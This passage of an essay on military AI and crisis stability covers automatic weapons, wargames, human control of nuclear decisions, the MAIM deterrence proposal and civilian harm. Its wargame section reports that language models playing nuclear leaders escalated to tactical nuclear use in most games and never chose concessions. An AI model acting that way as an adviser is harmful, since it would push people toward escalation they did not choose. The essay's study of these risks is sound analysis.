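| One operator, as above | 4 |
| Detection at 2 kilometres | 8 |
| Drones twice as fast | 2 |
| 2 seconds per decision | 10 |
| Five operators who never pick the same drone | 20 |

A defender could hire more operators or buy better radar, but the attacker can add drones more cheaply. The obvious answer is to make one decision for the whole swarm, authorising a gun to shoot at everything that approaches within a set area. Ships' crews already do this with the Phalanx. A defender could still refuse to delegate firing decisions to the gun, but would risk heavy losses.

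The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, found the same worry in China and the United States. Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human control, and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". CNAS warned that competition could make delegation to machines seem necessary, and that people might then lose control over how a war escalates or ends.

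Automatic counterattack is much more dangerous than automatic interception, which is not especially dangerous in itself because it destroys machines that are already attacking. Suppose two sides each have a system that automatically strikes back at anything it classifies as an attacker. Each system meets 100 harmless objects a day, such as birds or civilian drones, and mistakes 1 in 1,000 for an attacker. During a ten-day crisis the two systems classify 2,000 objects, and the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If people check every alarm and catch nine mistakes in ten, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

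These figures are invented, but they show why a low error rate is not very reassuring in a long standoff. They also suggest a rule that machines may shoot down what is coming at them, but a person must order any attack in return. This rule would not require counting weapons. Outsiders could hardly verify it, but each side would still have its own reason to follow it, since neither wants to start a war over a flock of birds mistaken for an attack.

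### What wargames and simulations show

Nobody can stage a real crisis to test these ideas, so the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes one in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. Players changed the level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The report also suggests that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. The exercise was exploratory, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how often.

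A more controlled experiment found no such effect. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran two tabletop exercises with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the organisers randomly divided the players into two groups facing the same fictional nuclear rival. One group had an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other did not know them. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference.

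With roughly 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested something different from RAND's game, because the organisers scripted the rival's moves and no player's own machine opened fire by itself. Knowing that a rival has AI may not make experienced officials reckless, but fast machines could still cause an incident before those officials had discussed it. The uninformed group wanted more diplomatic contact and a mutual understanding of each side's AI, which supports the case for talks between rivals.

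In more recent studies, AI models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the heads of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

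Over 329 turns, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the program's accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

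Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions, 76 of them about crises, and collected about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis questions, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. No model chose to use them more than 1.9 per cent of the time.

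Repetition explains part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of the games would have included nuclear use. The rest of the gap, up to 95 per cent, probably comes from the design. Payne's models were competing to win, each reacted to the other's escalation, and every game ended with a winner, so they had little reason to settle for a draw.

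Small changes in study design can alter the results considerably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, simulated a 14-day crisis among eight countries, all played by one small model. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut it by 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature, though their evidence came from a single model and ten runs of each version.

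*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether cultural associations in a particular language make models more restrained. Jensen and colleagues report that it found some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In their own study, all five runs of the same crisis question produced the same answer only 43 per cent of the time.

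These experiments give a reason for caution about AI advisers, whose recommendations could depend on a deadline or a choice of words that nobody had noticed. A government could reduce that risk by asking the same question several times in different words, but it might not have time in a short crisis. The experiments do not show how likely states are to use nuclear weapons, because the models faced no pressure from voters, generals or families, and Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial".

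### AI in nuclear command

Among military uses of AI, the idea of stability best fits nuclear command, control and communications. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, all of them would suffer in a nuclear war, and the central rule, that a person decides whether to launch, is simple. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised this in some form.

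President Biden and President Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The earlier formula for a rule's value helps explain why two rivals could agree on this without inspections. A leader who already wants to make that decision gives up almost nothing by promising to do so, and is hardly worse off than with no agreement if the other side breaks its promise.

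The promise covers only the final decision. AI could still interpret radar signals, estimate an enemy's intentions and rank the options for a president who has a few minutes to choose. The Arms Control Association reports that experts warn false or corrupted data could "poison" such systems and lead to a hasty launch. A person who sees only a false summary remains formally in control but has little chance of noticing the mistake. The 1983 false alarm ended safely in part because Petrov doubted the system's warning.

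The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records several governments explaining their votes on Mexico's 2025 resolution, which demands human control over nuclear command systems. India, which abstained, said that people would make its decisions on nuclear use, but that AI could improve command systems and that a technology as a whole "should not be stigmatized". Japan also abstained and asked for a balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes but thought the text neglected ways in which AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt also voted yes but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, which still refused to support it.

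India and Japan have a reasonable point about the benefits of AI, since software that recognised a faulty satellite warning could prevent a war. The resolution would permit that use, because it asks for human control over systems that include AI.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account of the talks, Xi also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI. Such channels are familiar from nuclear arms control, where hotlines have helped governments explain accidents since 1963.

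A broader promise followed in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI systems make (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He ranked the agreement among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the agreement as covering only major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

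The difference in scope is large. Taken literally, Bessent's version would ban a Phalanx from firing automatically, which neither navy is likely to accept for its own ships. In Geneva that same week, the United States had helped weaken the mandate on autonomous weapons. It was evidently willing to make China a general promise while resisting detailed commitments to all countries.

Non-nuclear states have kept up their own pressure. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 countries that had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

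### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A more ambitious use of the nuclear analogy concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every kind of mental work. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It argues that a country that controlled such a system could dominate its rivals, while one that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came too close, by quietly corrupting its training or destroying data centres. If every major power expected this, none would dare to race ahead. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear term "mutual assured destruction".

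Under mutual assured destruction, a state has time to wait because it can absorb an attack and then retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage is useful only before a rival's AI project succeeds, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. MAIM therefore rewards striking early, which undermines crisis stability.

That makes good information essential, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries cannot observe one another's progress reliably. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from a conflict over sabotage at 10. It would gain by attacking once it thought the chance of that dominance was above 10 per cent, and a rumour about a new data centre could be enough to push its estimate past that point.

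RAND published an assessment of MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), within days of the plan's publication. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence fails if even one important decision-maker does not understand it, and that progress in chips and algorithms would probably make any balance temporary. The paper also warns that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation, so rejecting MAIM does not make racing safe.

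Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the sensible course is to make those threats stable. They may be right that states would make such threats, but sabotage would still be dangerous, because preventive attacks are hard to keep limited and a government that lost a data centre might retaliate against a different kind of target.

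RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a defensive alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Of the two plans, this is closer to the logic of missile submarines, because a country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

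### Two meanings of stability

Both camps in the treaty debate appeal to stability but mean different things by it. The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons warn in their preambles of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to armed groups. These dangers affect every country, so the resolutions treat them as a reason for all states to help make rules.

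The major powers more often use "stability" for relations among themselves. The "strategic stability" that Trump, Xi and Putin endorsed in Shenzhen would come from a dialogue between three governments. They also use "destabilizing" as an accusation. In November 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate told the First Committee that Russia was developing "novel and destabilizing" nuclear systems.

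The two camps also disagree about whether stability must come before disarmament. Nuclear-armed states usually treat a stable relationship as a condition for disarmament. At the same meeting, New Zealand objected to this condition because it thought effective disarmament measures "would advance international stability". Iran and Zimbabwe, which both supported Mexico's text, added that reducing nuclear risks could not replace eliminating the weapons. Iran also said that the Middle East would not be stable while Israel kept its nuclear arsenal, so governments outside the group of major powers can also appeal to stability against their enemies.

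On autonomous weapons, the narrower meaning of stability suits governments that want to avoid a treaty. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent an accidental war while leaving both countries free to build whatever weapons they like. Costa Rica or Kiribati would benefit if the hotline worked but would have no say in how the two countries used it.

### Civilian harm and accountability

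A stable balance can be very dangerous for the people living under it. If two armies faced each other with equal numbers of drones that seek out and attack anything shaped like a person, neither would gain by striking first or by building faster, so the balance would be stable in both senses. A farmer who walked into a field between them could still be killed, and the death would not make the balance any less stable.

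Stability also depends on each side being able to hurt the other. A government that used Kargu-2 drones against rebels, or against a neighbour without air defences, would face no comparable threat. Many of the states that want a treaty fear this kind of unequal war. Others worry about gangs or police forces, which a balance between armies cannot restrain.

The idea of stability also doesn't help decide who should answer for a wrongful death. *Meaningful human command* (2023) addresses this problem through "advance control directives", in which people set out beforehand how they intend an autonomous weapon to act, so that they remain morally and legally responsible. Such a record would help a court far more than a planner comparing two arsenals. The logs could also be valuable to a victim's family after a war, even if they are too weak to reassure an enemy beforehand.

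Humanitarian law, in turn, does not address escalation. An automatic counterattack could comply with it, hitting only military targets and causing no excessive civilian harm, and still turn a border incident into a war. The Geneva expert group's report covers only humanitarian law, so it would not prevent this. Some limits, however, would both protect civilians and reduce the risk of escalation. If a Harpy may search only a stretch of open sea, for no more than two hours, it will not hit a radar beside a school, and it will not still be searching for targets if the two governments agree to a ceasefire later that day.
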